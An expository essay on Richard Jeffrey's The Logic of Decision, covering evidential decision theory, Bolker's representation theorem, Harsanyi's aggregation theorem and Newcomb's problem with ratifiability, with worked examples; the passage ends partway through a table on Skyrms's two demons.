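# Richard Jeffrey's The Logic of Decision and Evidential Decision Theory

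## Jeffrey's proposal: acts, states and outcomes as propositions with a desirability

*The Logic of Decision* is a book by the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1926–2002) about how a person's beliefs, preferences and choices ought to fit together. McGraw-Hill published it in 1965, and the University of Chicago Press published a second edition in 1983 and a corrected paperback in 1990. The book is a work of normative decision theory, which is about the conditions an agent's preferences should meet. What people in fact prefer is a question for psychology. Jeffrey's central idea is that acts, circumstances and results are all propositions, things that can be true or false. An agent who can rank propositions by how welcome their truth would be can rank acts in the same way, since "I do this act" is itself a proposition. His rule for choosing acts later became known as evidential decision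 theory.

Jeffrey came to the subject from logic and the theory of probability. He studied in Chicago with the logical positivist Rudolf Carnap, worked on the design of computers at MIT, and took his doctorate at Princeton in 1957 under the philosopher of science Carl Hempel. Jeffrey, in *Richard Jeffrey, Curriculum Vitae*, dated his "long labor" on the book to 1960–64 and credited its delivery to the "merciful midwifery" of Ethan Bolker and Kurt Gödel. Gödel, the logician, had invited him to spend 1963–64 at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and there he finished it, according to the philosopher James Joyce in the biographical entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*. Bolker, a mathematician, supplied the theorem on which the system rests. Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, recalls that he had first studied orderings of this kind in the hope of proving something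 about the algebras used in quantum mechanics. He never came close, he adds, but the mathematics fitted Jeffrey's preferences. Late in life Jeffrey told an audience that he had had "two good ideas", and Hájek, in *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey*, reports that the logic of decision was one of them. (The other was a rule for revising probabilities when experience makes nothing certain.)

### Expected utility and Savage's acts

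Jeffrey set out to improve the theory that one should prefer the option with the greatest expected utility. A utility is a number for how good the agent considers an outcome, and an expected utility is the average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to derive utilities for someone choosing a holiday who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, then find the lottery between them that she likes exactly as much as Bangkok. If that lottery has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If Amsterdam had utility 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have utility 4, and the numbers would represent the same preferences.

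Lotteries come with their chances attached. Most decisions do not, and the agent has to rely on her own opinion about what will happen. The statistician Leonard Savage built the best-known theory for such cases in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). It has three kinds of object. States are features of the world that the agent cannot control and is uncertain about, such as rain. Consequences are what she cares about, such as a miserable wet walk. An act is a function: it assigns a consequence to every state. Going for a stroll without an umbrella is the function that assigns "very comfortable stroll" to dry weather and "miserable wet stroll" to rain. The expected utility of an act f is then

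EU(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s, P(s) is the probability of a state and u(f(s)) is the utility of what the act yields there.

Savage wanted to recover the agent's probabilities from her preferences. For example, if she chooses a prize conditional on rain over the same prize conditional on a train strike, he can infer that she thinks rain is more likely. This method works in general only if she has a preference between all such arrangements of prizes, so Savage has her rank every function from states to consequences, whether or not anyone could perform it as an act. With two kinds of weather and three kinds of stroll (very comfortable, comfortable, or wet and miserable), there are nine functions. Nobody could perform the one that yields a wet and miserable stroll in both rain and dry weather, or the one that yields a wet and miserable stroll when it is dry and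 a very comfortable one when it rains.

More careful descriptions make matters worse. Savage's axioms require a consequence to be equally good in every state in which it occurs. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so the consequence "I drink lemonade" has to be replaced with "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But then some function assigns "I drink lemonade in hot weather" to the state in which the weather is cold, and the agent must say how much she would like that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, some consider such nonsensical acts the main problem with Savage's result. James Dreier has argued that they matter less than this, but it is hard to see what it would mean to prefer a contradiction.

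### A single ranking of propositions

Jeffrey's solution starts from the observation that how a person comes by a gain may matter as much as the gain. He repeats this point in a later chapter titled *Decision*. For example, a person may prefer work to theft as a chancy way of making $1,000. We can represent this preference by splitting each state into a version in which she works and a version in which she steals. But once the states include her choices, there is no longer any reason to treat acts separately. There is one space of possible worlds, and each world settles both what the agent does and how everything else turns out. A proposition is a set of such worlds, and to choose is to decide to make some proposition true.

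Samet and Schmeidler (2023), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, note that Jeffrey's model, unlike Savage's, has no consequences and assigns both probability and utility to the same set of propositions. The agent can rank a sunny day tomorrow above a rainy one even though she has no control over the weather. Acts differ from other propositions only in that she has the power to make them true. She has to rank only propositions she thinks possible. "I drink lemonade in hot weather, and the weather is cold" has probability zero, so it has no place in the ranking.

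Jeffrey's agent assigns probabilities to her own acts, as she does to any other proposition, and so sees herself somewhat as an onlooker would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this arguably a weakness in a theory meant to capture the decision-maker's point of view, though possibly one without consequences.

How good is it, then, for a proposition to be true? That depends on the ways in which it could be true and on how probable each of them is, given that it is true. Jeffrey's measure, the desirability of X, is the expected utility of the world on the condition that X holds. To compute it, take any partition, meaning a set of propositions of which exactly one must be true, and write

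des(X) = Σ P(E given X) × des(X and E),

where E runs over the members of the partition. (Members that X rules out have no weight and drop from the sum.)

The word "any" is important. Suppose that X is "I go for a stroll without an umbrella", and take these invented figures:

| Weather | Probability given the stroll | Desirability of the stroll in that weather |
|---|---|---|
| Cold and wet | .2 | 0 |
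| Warm and wet | .2 | 4 |
| Cold and dry | .2 | 7 |
| Warm and dry | .4 | 10 |

Adding up the rows gives the stroll a desirability of 0 + 0.8 + 1.4 + 4 = 6.2. The result is the same if the possibilities are divided by rain alone. Given a stroll, rain has probability .4 and dry weather .6, and a wet stroll has desirability 2 and a dry one 9, so the total is .4 × 2 + .6 × 9 = 6.2. If they are divided by temperature instead, cold has probability .4 and warmth .6, and a cold stroll has desirability 3.5 and a warm one 8, which again makes 6.2. This property, called partition invariance, holds because P(E given X) × P(w given X and E) = P(w given X) for any world w in which X and E are both true, so each world has the same weight in the total however the worlds are grouped.

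Savage's formula lacks this property. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, points out that it is guaranteed to give the right value only for "grand world" decisions, in which the states are so detailed that, together with the agent's act, they settle everything she cares about. People always frame actual decisions more coarsely, and Joyce holds that a theory they can use must give the same answer however they divide up the possibilities. Jeffrey's theory does so because it doesn't need a most detailed level of description. The desirability of a dry stroll is itself an average over the ways the stroll might go, and the desirability of each of those is an average in turn, so the distinction between utility and *expected* utility disappears.

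### Averages and news

From the same formula follows the property that gives Jeffrey's theory its characteristic shape. Let A and B be incompatible propositions, and apply the formula to "A or B", with A and not-A as the partition. "A or B, and A" is just A. "A or B, and not A" is just B. So

des(A or B) = w × des(A) + (1 − w) × des(B), where w = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)).

The desirability of a disjunction of two incompatible propositions is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities. It therefore lies between the two, just as the average mark of two school classes pooled lies between the averages of the classes. Bolker expresses the same fact by writing a proposition's desirability as its total value divided by its probability. The total value is the sum of the utilities of the worlds where the proposition is true, each weighted by that world's probability. Both total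 values and probabilities add when incompatible propositions are combined.

The condition that A and B be incompatible is necessary. Suppose three cases are equally probable: only A is true (desirability 10), only B is true (desirability 10), and both are true (desirability 0). Then A and B each have desirability 5, but "A or B" has a desirability of about 6.7, because the case where both are true makes up half of the probability of A and of B, but only a third of the probability of "A or B".

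Averaging also explains why Jeffrey could speak of preference as preference between items of news. Let T be a proposition that must be true, such as "it will rain or it will not". Its desirability is the expected utility of the world as the agent now sees it. Learning X changes that expected utility from des(T) to des(X), so the news is good if des(X) is higher and bad if it is lower. If she is already certain of X, then supposing X true alters none of her probabilities, and des(X) equals des(T). If the zero of the scale is set at des(T), what she already knows has a news value of zero, even if she is glad of it. Someone sure of her good health has no less reason to value it than a neighbour who is waiting for test results, but only the neighbour could get good news by learning that she is healthy.

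Since X and not-X are incompatible and one of them must be true, their weighted average is des(T). A little rearrangement gives

des(not-X) − des(T) = [P(X) / P(not-X)] × (des(T) − des(X)).

How good it would be to hear that a bad thing is false therefore depends on how bad the thing is and also on how strongly one expected it. This is enough to upset an inference that looks like plain common sense: if you prefer A to B, you must prefer B's falsity to A's. Jeffrey's counterexample in *Decision* goes by the name "death before dishonor". Let A be "you are dead tomorrow" and B "you are dishonoured today", and suppose that you mean to kill yourself if dishonoured. The probabilities and desirabilities are these:

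| Case | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Dead and dishonoured | .33 | 0 |
| Dead, not dishonoured | .33 | 1 |
| Alive and dishonoured | .01 | −100 |
| Alive, not dishonoured | .33 | 10 |

Death has desirability (.33 × 0 + .33 × 1) / .66 = 0.5. Dishonour has desirability (.33 × 0 − .01 × 100) / .34, or about −2.9, because it carries a one in 34 chance of living on in disgrace. So you prefer death to dishonour, which fits the motto. Not being dishonoured has desirability 5.5, since it leaves an even chance of an honourable death or an honourable life. Not being dead has desirability (−1 + 3.3) / .34, or about 6.8, since survival almost certainly means survival with honour. So you would also rather learn that you will live than that you will keep your honour.

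The formula explains the reversal. Your prospects currently have a desirability of 2.63. News of dishonour would lower that by about 5.6 points, and news of death by only 2.1. But death is nearly twice as probable as not, so news that it won't happen would raise desirability by about 1.9 times 2.1 points, whereas ruling out dishonour, which is improbable, would raise it by only about half of 5.6.

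Jeffrey thought of such exercises as logic in the strict sense. An argument about preferences is valid if its conclusion holds under every assignment of probabilities and utilities that makes its premises true, and a set of preferences is consistent if at least one assignment fits it. Consistency is all the theory requires. *The Logic of Decision* says on its first page that the numbers reflect the agent's actual beliefs and preferences, "irrespective of factual or moral justification". Hájek uses Hume's example to show how permissive this is. Decision theory does not rule out preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. Bolker's theorem answers the question of whether a set of preferences can be represented by such numbers at all.

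### The rule for choosing acts

Jeffrey needed no new apparatus for the choice of acts. A rational agent chooses, from the propositions she can make true, one that is at least as desirable as every alternative. In other words, she does what she would be gladdest to learn she had done. Joyce calls this the "evidential" rule, because des(A) measures how strongly the truth of A indicates good things to come.

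The rule is useful when acts affect the states. One example is a smoker who enjoys smoking, believes that it causes cancer, and is wondering whether to quit.

| | No cancer | Cancer | Chance of cancer | Desirability of the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 1 | .093 | 90.8 |
| Quit | 95 | 0 | .025 | 92.6 |

The two chances of cancer come from Jeffrey's *Decision*. The four utilities are a reconstruction that reproduces the differences he published between the acts, which are −1.8 for this case and 4.2 and 4.96 for a variant of it.

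For the smoker, quitting has a desirability of .975 × 95 + .025 × 0, about 92.6, and continuing has a desirability of .907 × 100 + .093 × 1, about 90.8. Quitting is therefore the better choice, but a dominance argument favours continuing. If he will get cancer, he is better off having smoked (1 against 0), and if he will not, he is also better off having smoked (100 against 95). Continuing is better in each state, so it *dominates* quitting. Jeffrey treats this argument as a fallacy in the opening chapter of his book, in a section headed "Dominance, and a Fallacy". It compares the acts within each state as though each state had the same probability whichever act he chose, when the main reason for quitting is to make cancer less probable.

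If the chance of cancer were the same p on either course, the argument would be sound, because continuing would be better by 5 − 4p, which is positive for every p. More generally, Wolfgang Schwarz shows in the textbook chapter *Why MEU?* that when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, an act's desirability equals its expected utility calculated with unconditional probabilities. Jeffrey's formula therefore agrees with Savage's wherever Savage's is safe to use.

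A follower of Savage can answer the smoker example by redrawing the table so that the states are the ways the smoker's body is disposed to react, rather than "cancer" and "no cancer". Suppose there is a 2.5% chance that he will get cancer whatever he does, a 6.8% chance that he will get it only if he continues, and a 90.7% chance that he will escape it either way. His choice does not affect which disposition he has. Savage's formula now yields 90.8 for continuing and 92.6 for quitting, as Jeffrey's did. But on the first table, with one fixed probability of cancer for both acts, it favoured continuing. Savage's formula can therefore recommend opposite choices in the same decision depending on how the states are described, so whoever uses it must know which description to trust.

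The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that a suitable table may always exist, but objects that picking it out requires prior information about which states the agent regards as independent of her acts. Savage hoped to infer those beliefs, among others, from her preferences. Jeffrey's agent can describe her problem using whatever states occur to her, since P(E given X) already accounts for any connection between the act and the state.

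The smoker believes that cigarettes cause cancer, but his belief enters the calculation only as the difference between .093 and .025. Someone who thought smoking was merely correlated with cancer could assign the same two numbers, and by the rule he should quit too. Jeffrey intended this, and titled a section of the book "Our Theory Is Noncausal". Newcomb's problem, the best-known objection to the rule, is based on this feature.

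## Bolker's theorem: deriving probability and desirability from preference

The calculations so far started from probabilities and desirabilities and arrived at preferences. But people don't have such numbers in their heads, and a critic may fairly ask why a sensible person's preferences should look as if they came from them. A representation theorem starts instead from a bare ranking and shows that any ranking that obeys certain axioms fits some assignment of probabilities and utilities. Anyone who accepts the axioms as conditions on rational preference then has to accept the arithmetic too. Philosophers in the tradition of Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Savage also hoped to use such theorems to infer a person's degrees of belief from her preferences, and so to show that rational belief must obey the laws of probability. Bolker's theorem supports the arithmetic but does not fulfill this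 further hope.

Bolker published the theorem as pure mathematics in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966). The quotient is desirability, which is total value divided by probability. He explained how the theorem bears on Jeffrey's model a year later, in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). The theorem was older than *The Logic of Decision*, and Jeffrey acknowledged in *Axiomatizing the logic of decision* (1978) that it had made the book possible.

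### The axioms

The second edition has five axioms, which *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (Armendt 1988) lists in order. Below, X ≻ Y means that the agent ranks X above Y, and X ~ Y means that she ranks them equally.

The propositions must form a complete atomless Boolean algebra. A Boolean algebra is a set of propositions that contains the negation of every member and the disjunction of any two. It is complete if it contains the disjunction of any collection of incompatible members, even an infinite one. It is atomless if every possible member follows from some more specific possible member.

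Atomlessness is a technical assumption. No one has views on infinitely many propositions, and no one is irrational for lacking them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the assumption by pointing out that we can split any way in which X might be true according to how a coin would land if someone tossed it, then split each half again with another toss. But the assumption also has a philosophical consequence. As Broome (1990) points out in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, no member of an atomless algebra can describe a single world completely, so none can serve as a Savage consequence, whose value does not depend on the agent's beliefs.

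Continuity, also a technical axiom, concerns chains of propositions in which each implies the next, such as "the letter comes within one day", "within two days", and so on. The limit of this chain is "the letter comes some day". If a chain's limit ranks strictly between A and B, then every member from some point on must also rank strictly between them. The same holds for chains that run towards ever more specific propositions. The axiom excludes rankings that jump at the limit, which no countably additive probability could reproduce.

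The ranking must also be transitive and complete. Transitivity means that if X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Completeness means that for any two propositions, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity is plausibly a requirement of rationality, although some philosophers dispute this. Completeness is much harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between becoming a dancer and becoming a doctor in a remote region, where it seems a rational person could lack a definite preference. A weaker reading of completeness requires only that she could fill the gaps in her ranking without violating the other axioms. Joyce recommends such a reading for axioms about belief, and it makes completeness of preference easier to accept as well.

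Averaging applies to incompatible propositions A and B:

- if A ≻ B, then A ≻ (A or B) ≻ B;
- if A ~ B, then A ~ (A or B) ~ B.

This is the most convincing of the axioms as a principle of reason. If "A or B" is true, then either A is true or B is, so the disjunction can hardly be better than both or worse than both. The axiom is also weaker than its counterpart in the usual theory of lotteries, the independence axiom. The independence axiom implies, among much else, that a lottery between two prizes ranks between them *whatever* chances we attach to the prizes, whereas in Jeffrey's theory A and B keep the probabilities they already have. As Broome notes, the theory therefore does not need the much-criticised independence axiom.

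Averaging also explains why Jeffrey's agent ranks only propositions she thinks possible. If B had probability zero, "A or B" would be as desirable as A, so the strict inequality would fail.

The last axiom, impartiality, is the least transparent. Let A and B be incompatible, with A ~ B. Suppose that there is some C, incompatible with both and ranked elsewhere, for which

(A or C) ~ (B or C).

Then (A or D) ~ (B or D) for every D incompatible with A and B.

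### The test behind impartiality

The axiom makes sense once we see what the comparison with C is for. Let A and B both have desirability d, and let C have a different desirability, e. By the desirability formula,

des(A or C) = [P(A) × d + P(C) × e] / [P(A) + P(C)] = d + (e − d) × P(C) / [P(A) + P(C)],

and des(B or C) is the same with P(B) in place of P(A). Since e − d and P(C) are not zero, the two are equal exactly when P(A) = P(B). So we can find out whether the agent thinks A and B equally probable without asking her about probability at all. We ask whether she is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C".

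Suppose A and B have desirability 2 and probabilities .1 and .3, and C has desirability 10 and probability .1. Then "A or C" has desirability 6 and "B or C" only 4, because C makes up half of the probability of "A or C" but only a quarter of that of "B or C". If the agent prefers "A or C", she must think A less probable than B. If C were less desirable than A and B, she would prefer "B or C" instead.

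Impartiality guarantees that if A and B come out equally probable with one test proposition C, they do so with every other. Without some such guarantee, the preferences would not determine whether A and B are equally probable.

Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it," and justified it by our prior confidence in the result we hope to deduce from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tries to show that rationality requires it. If you are indifferent between A and B, and also between "A or C" and "B or C" for some better C, you must think A and B equally probable. Otherwise you would prefer the disjunction that gave you the higher chance of C. But then "A or D" and "B or D" also offer equal chances of D, so you should be indifferent between those too.

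That argument is persuasive, but it assumes that the agent already weighs things by their probabilities, which is what the theorem is supposed to establish. Broome makes this objection and then shows that Savage has the same problem. Savage's test, which stakes prizes on events, needs a postulate that the result does not depend on which prizes he uses. The reason for believing this postulate also comes from expected utility theory. Armendt finds the other four axioms fairly innocuous, but he thinks people violate impartiality when they take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

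In a 1998 talk on *The Logic of Decision*, more than thirty years after proving the theorem, Bolker called the impartiality axiom a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". The description makes sense because "A or C" works like a lottery ticket with C as the prize, and impartiality ensures that the odds on the ticket don't vary with the prize. The axiom thus brings back some of the structure of the artificial lotteries that Jeffrey had dispensed with.

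Bolker also identified what impartiality adds to the other axioms. Those axioms guarantee an additive measure for each level x on the desirability scale, which is zero for propositions at that level, negative for better ones and positive for worse ones. With impartiality, a single probability and a single total value generate all of these measures by the formula x × P(A) − value(A). Without it, a ranking would still satisfy the averaging condition, but one probability function might not work for every level of the scale. Bolker compared impartiality to the parallel postulate in geometry and asked how much decision theory one could do without it.

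### Existence and uniqueness

By the existence theorem, any ranking that satisfies the five axioms has a probability function P and a desirability function des, related by Jeffrey's formula, such that X ranks at least as high as Y exactly when des(X) ≥ des(Y). The proof is hard, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no known introduction to it suitable for students.

The equiprobability test lets us derive probability ratios from preferences. Suppose B splits into three incompatible parts, each of which ranks with A and passes the test for being as probable as A. Then B is three times as probable as A. Because the algebra is atomless, we can keep dividing propositions and measure such ratios as finely as we like. But the test only compares propositions that rank together, and preferences do not in general fix the probability ratio between propositions at different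 levels.

Bolker's uniqueness theorem states exactly how much. Set the desirability of the tautology T to 0, and let some proposition with desirability 1 fix the unit. If P and des represent the agent's preferences, then so do

P′(X) = P(X) × (1 + c × des(X)),

des′(X) = des(X) × (1 + c) / (1 + c × des(X)),

for any number c that keeps 1 + c × des(X) uniformly positive, that is, above some fixed positive number for every X.

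P′(X) equals P(X) plus c times the total value of X. Both of these add over incompatible propositions, so P′ does too. The tautology has total value 0, so P′(T) is still 1. Multiplying the two equations shows that each proposition's new total value is its old one times 1 + c, so des′ is again a total value divided by a probability, as the theory requires. The order of preference does not change, because des′(X) rises whenever des(X) rises. Desirabilities of 0 and 1 also stay the same, so this freedom is additional to the harmless freedom to choose the zero and unit of the scale.

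For example, suppose A and B form a partition, every part of A has desirability 1, and every part of B has desirability −2/3. If P(A) = .4, the tautology has desirability .4 × 1 − .6 × 2/3 = 0, as it should. Now let c = .5.

| | P | des | P′ | des′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .4 | 1 | .6 | 1 |
| B | .6 | −2/3 | .4 | −1.5 |

One column describes someone who thinks B is more likely than A, and another describes someone who thinks the reverse, yet they have the same preferences. Every proposition in this example consists of some fraction of A and some fraction of B, and propositions with a higher ratio of the A fraction to the B fraction are better. Both people agree about those fractions, so they rank all the propositions the same way. The person who thinks B, the bad case, is less likely also thinks it is worse, and these two differences offset each other in the ranking.

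The constant c can take any value between −1 and 1.5, since 1 + c and 1 − 2c/3 must both be positive. P′(A) is .4 × (1 + c), so the preferences are compatible with any probability for A strictly between 0 and 1. They do fix the probability of any proposition X that ranks with the tautology, because then des(X) = 0 and so P′(X) = P(X).

The positivity condition also shows when the representation is unique. If desirabilities have no upper limit, c cannot be negative, since a large enough des(X) would make 1 + c × des(X) negative. If they have no lower limit, c cannot be positive. So c has to be 0 only if desirabilities are unbounded in both directions, in which case the preferences determine a single probability function.

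Whether anyone's preferences are or should be unbounded is controversial. Joyce thinks they should not be, because of the St Petersburg paradox. If there are prizes of utility 2, 4, 8 and so on without end, a gamble that offers them with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on has infinite expected utility. Broome replies on Jeffrey's behalf that such a gamble attaches chosen probabilities to the prizes, which Jeffrey's framework does not allow. Each proposition keeps the probability it has, and very good ones may be improbable enough for the sum to stay finite. Broome also complains that neither Bolker nor Jeffrey explained intuitively what distinguishes an unbounded ranking from a bounded one. The representation will probably not be unique.

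### Do preferences have to fix beliefs?

In Jeffrey's theory, even a complete record of a rational person's preferences may not settle which of two things she thinks likelier. This is a serious defect for anyone who thinks that a person's preferences are the only evidence of her beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it may be one of the main reasons economists have largely ignored the theory. They have traditionally distrusted claims about beliefs that behaviour could not establish.

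Joyce shows further that an agent with bounded preferences can satisfy all of Bolker's axioms, hold every comparative belief that her preferences commit her to, and still have beliefs that no probability function fits. She might, for example, be more confident of X than of Y and also more confident of not-X than of not-Y. Her preferences don't settle these comparisons, so the axioms don't prevent her from making them incoherently. In this framework, therefore, the laws of probability can't be derived from rational preference alone.

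Joyce rejects as absurd any attempt to save it by ruling that a rational person has only the beliefs her preferences force on her. Under that rule, someone with moderate desires could not compare the likelihood of very good and very bad events, though she could if she cared about them more strongly. Yet even a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can still think some events unlikely.

The alternative is to adopt a theory that delivers unique probabilities, such as Savage's. Joyce objects that these theories obtain uniqueness by assuming preferences that no one could be expected to have. For any two events X and Y, there must be prospects whose outcomes are exactly as good if X happens as if Y happens, and likewise if they fail to happen. If X is a lasting peace and Y a nuclear war, it is hard to imagine what those outcomes could be. Broome also attributes the difference in uniqueness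 to the impossible gambles that other theories require the agent to rank. Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his theory was that it left the agent's actual beliefs about causes undisturbed, though this means that preferences determine probabilities less tightly.

Richard Bradley has shown that uniqueness is restored if the agent also ranks conditional propositions of the form "if X, then Y" and her ranking obeys some further axioms. Joyce objects that this too requires an implausibly rich supply of propositions, since for any X and Y there must be some Z such that the agent is indifferent between X and "Y and Z".

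His own repair is to stop relying on preferences alone. He adds a confidence ranking, which orders propositions by how confident the agent is of them, and gives it its own axioms. The main one, from de Finetti, is that if Z is incompatible with X and with Y, she is at least as confident of X as of Y exactly when she is at least as confident of "X or Z" as of "Y or Z". If the ranking is also atomless and satisfies a continuity condition due to the mathematician Villegas, such axioms determine a unique probability function.

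Joyce then needs conditions to link the two rankings. Under the first, the agent gives X no credence exactly when adding X as an alternative to some proposition ranked differently from X leaves that proposition's rank unchanged. The second extends the idea of impartiality. Suppose that Z is better than X, and X is at least as good as Y, but "X or Z" is worse than "Y or Z". Adding X to Z lowers its rank more than adding Y does, even though X is no worse than Y, so the agent must be at least as confident of X as of Y. Given all this, Joyce proves that exactly one probability function fits both rankings.

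In the example, if her confidence ranking shows that A has probability .6, then c must be (.6 − .4) / (.4 × 1) = .5, and B's desirability is −1.5. The probability of any one proposition that is not neutral is enough to determine c.

The repair assumes that belief obeys the laws of probability instead of deriving this from preference, so it does not rescue the old project. Joyce thinks this is as it should be, and he seems right unless one has independent reasons for reducing belief to preference. According to Joyce's entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, Jeffrey counted the indeterminacy as an advantage, because real beliefs and desires are mostly imprecise, and he thought the uniqueness that other theories offer was spurious. He would represent a person's state of mind by a set of pairs, each a probability function with its own desirability function. In the example, one pair gives A a probability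 of .4 and B a desirability of −2/3, and another gives them .6 and −1.5.

### The cost for Harsanyi's theorem

The looser representation matters in ethics and economics too. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that many have read as an argument for utilitarianism. Suppose each person's preferences and society's preferences all obey expected utility theory. Suppose too that society is indifferent whenever everyone is, and prefers one thing to another whenever someone does and nobody has the opposite preference. Then we can choose the utility scales so that social utility is the sum of individual utilities.

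Broome tested this in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework and found that these conditions are not enough. In one of his counterexamples, two people agree that four cases are equally probable. Society's probabilities and desirabilities are as follows:

| Case | Desirability for the first person | Desirability for the second | Social desirability | Each person's probability | Social probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
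| Both lose | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Only the second gains | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Both gain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Only the first gains | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 |

If a proposition has desirability a for the first person and b for the second, its social desirability is 2(a + b) / (4 + a − b). This rises with both a and b, so the social preference never contradicts a unanimous one. But the social probability of "only the first gains" is three times that of "only the second gains", although both people think them equally probable. No change of scale that Bolker's theorem allows makes the three probability functions agree or turns the social desirability into a sum.

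Broome recovers Harsanyi's conclusion by adding two strong assumptions. The first is that everyone's preferences are unbounded in both directions. The second is that for each person and each proposition, there is another proposition that she ranks equally with it but that everyone else ranks equally with the tautology. Most people rank nuclear war near the bottom, so for each of them there would have to be something she considers just as bad but everyone else is indifferent to, which Broome finds implausible. A version of the theorem with objective probabilities requires only that each person prefers some prospect to another while everyone else is indifferent between the two.

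He had expected the opposite, since a wider choice of utility functions should make it easier to find some that add up. The outcome made him suspicious of the theorem in its usual settings, where social preferences may have to be utilitarian only because the theory makes both people and society rank causally impossible gambles.

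## Newcomb's problem, ratifiability and Jeffrey's later reply

Newcomb's problem is a choice in which one act is strong evidence that you will get a fortune but does nothing to cause it. It is named after the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. You see two boxes. The transparent one contains $1,000, and the opaque one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box, or both. A predictor examined you earlier, put the million in the opaque box if they predicted you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. You know all this, and you believe that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice a person makes.

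| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

If utility goes by dollars, Jeffrey's rule favours one box by a wide margin:

des(one box) = .99 × 1,000,000 + .01 × 0 = 990,000,

des(both boxes) = .01 × 1,001,000 + .99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

But taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either column, so it dominates. According to the *Preface to this edition* (2016) of Ellery Eells's *Rational Decision and Causality*, Nozick presented the problem as a conflict between dominance and Jeffrey's theory, which most philosophers knew at the time.

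Philosophers who sided with dominance went on to develop causal decision theory, a family of rules that rate an act by what it is expected to bring about and leave out what it merely indicates. The simplest version applies Savage's formula, with its unconditional probabilities, to states K that the agent's act cannot influence. The result is the act's causal expected utility:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × des(A and K).

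If m is your probability that the million is in the box, taking one box has a U of 1,000,000m and taking both has a U of 1,000,000m + 1,000, which is higher whatever m is.

The predictor doesn't have to be nearly this good. Jeffrey points out in *Decision* that taking one box has the higher desirability as long as it raises the probability of the million by more than .001. A predictor who is right 50.1% of the time is good enough.

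One-boxers argue that you should use the probabilities you actually have for your own case. You expect to leave with a million if you take one box and a thousand if you take both, because that is what happened to nearly everyone who chose before you. It seems odd to call a policy rational when you can foresee that it will leave you poorer.

Two-boxers reply that the money is already in the box or it isn't. A friend who could see inside would advise you to take both boxes, whatever she saw. One-boxers tend to be rich because the predictor gave them a better pair of boxes to choose from, and each of them could have had another $1,000 by taking both. The smoker was wrong to rely on dominance because quitting would lower his risk, but here nothing you do can affect the contents of the box. The two sides agree on all the payoffs and probabilities, but disagree about whether a reason to *hope*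 you will do something is a reason to do it.

### Choosing for the person who has chosen

Jeffrey came to think that two-boxers were right, but he wanted to reach their answer without adding causal notions to his theory. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* he proposed that a choice should be ratifiable. Informally, an act is ratifiable if it has the highest desirability under the probabilities you would have once you had finally decided on it. Sobel (1986) quotes Jeffrey's maxim for this idea in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

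The test relies on a distinction between deciding and doing. Suppose you have decided on one box, so you are 99% sure of the million, but you somehow take both. If you learn nothing more about the prediction from this slip, you should expect 991,000 from taking both boxes and 990,000 from taking one, so one-boxing fails. If you have decided on both boxes, you should expect 11,000 from taking both and 10,000 from taking one, so two-boxing passes.

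Jeffrey gave no formal definition. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, supplies one that conditions on the act itself and uses causal expected utility to make the comparison. Let

U(B given A) = Σ P(K given A) × des(B and K).

U(B given A) is how good B would be if the states had the probabilities that A indicates. An act A is ratifiable if U(A given A) is at least as great as U(B given A) for every alternative B. U(A given A) equals des(A), but U(B given A) need not equal des(B). In Newcomb's problem, the definition yields the same four numbers as before, and only two-boxing is ratifiable.

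These numbers depend on treating the contents of the opaque box as the states. If the states were instead "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", one-boxing would be ratifiable. Given that you take one box, the prediction is probably right, and in that state taking both boxes would pay only 1,000. U(both given one) would therefore be 11,000, against 990,000 for one box. These states are the wrong ones to use because your choice affects whether the prediction is right, though it can't affect what the prediction was. We need a causal judgment to see this, and Skyrms argues more generally that Jeffrey's framework can define ratifiability only once someone has picked out states beyond the agent's influence. Anyone who has such states can choose the act with the highest U without testing for ratifiability. Skyrms values ratifiability mainly as a link between individual choice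 and the equilibrium concepts of game theory.

### Two demons

Even with the right states, the test does not always single out one act. Skyrms describes a Nice Demon, who rewards you for acting as it predicted, and a Mean Demon, who punishes you for doing so. In both cases you are certain that the demon has predicted correctly.

| | Nice: act 1 predicted | Nice: act 2 predicted | Mean: act 1 predicted | Mean: act 2 predicted |
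|---|---|---|---|---|
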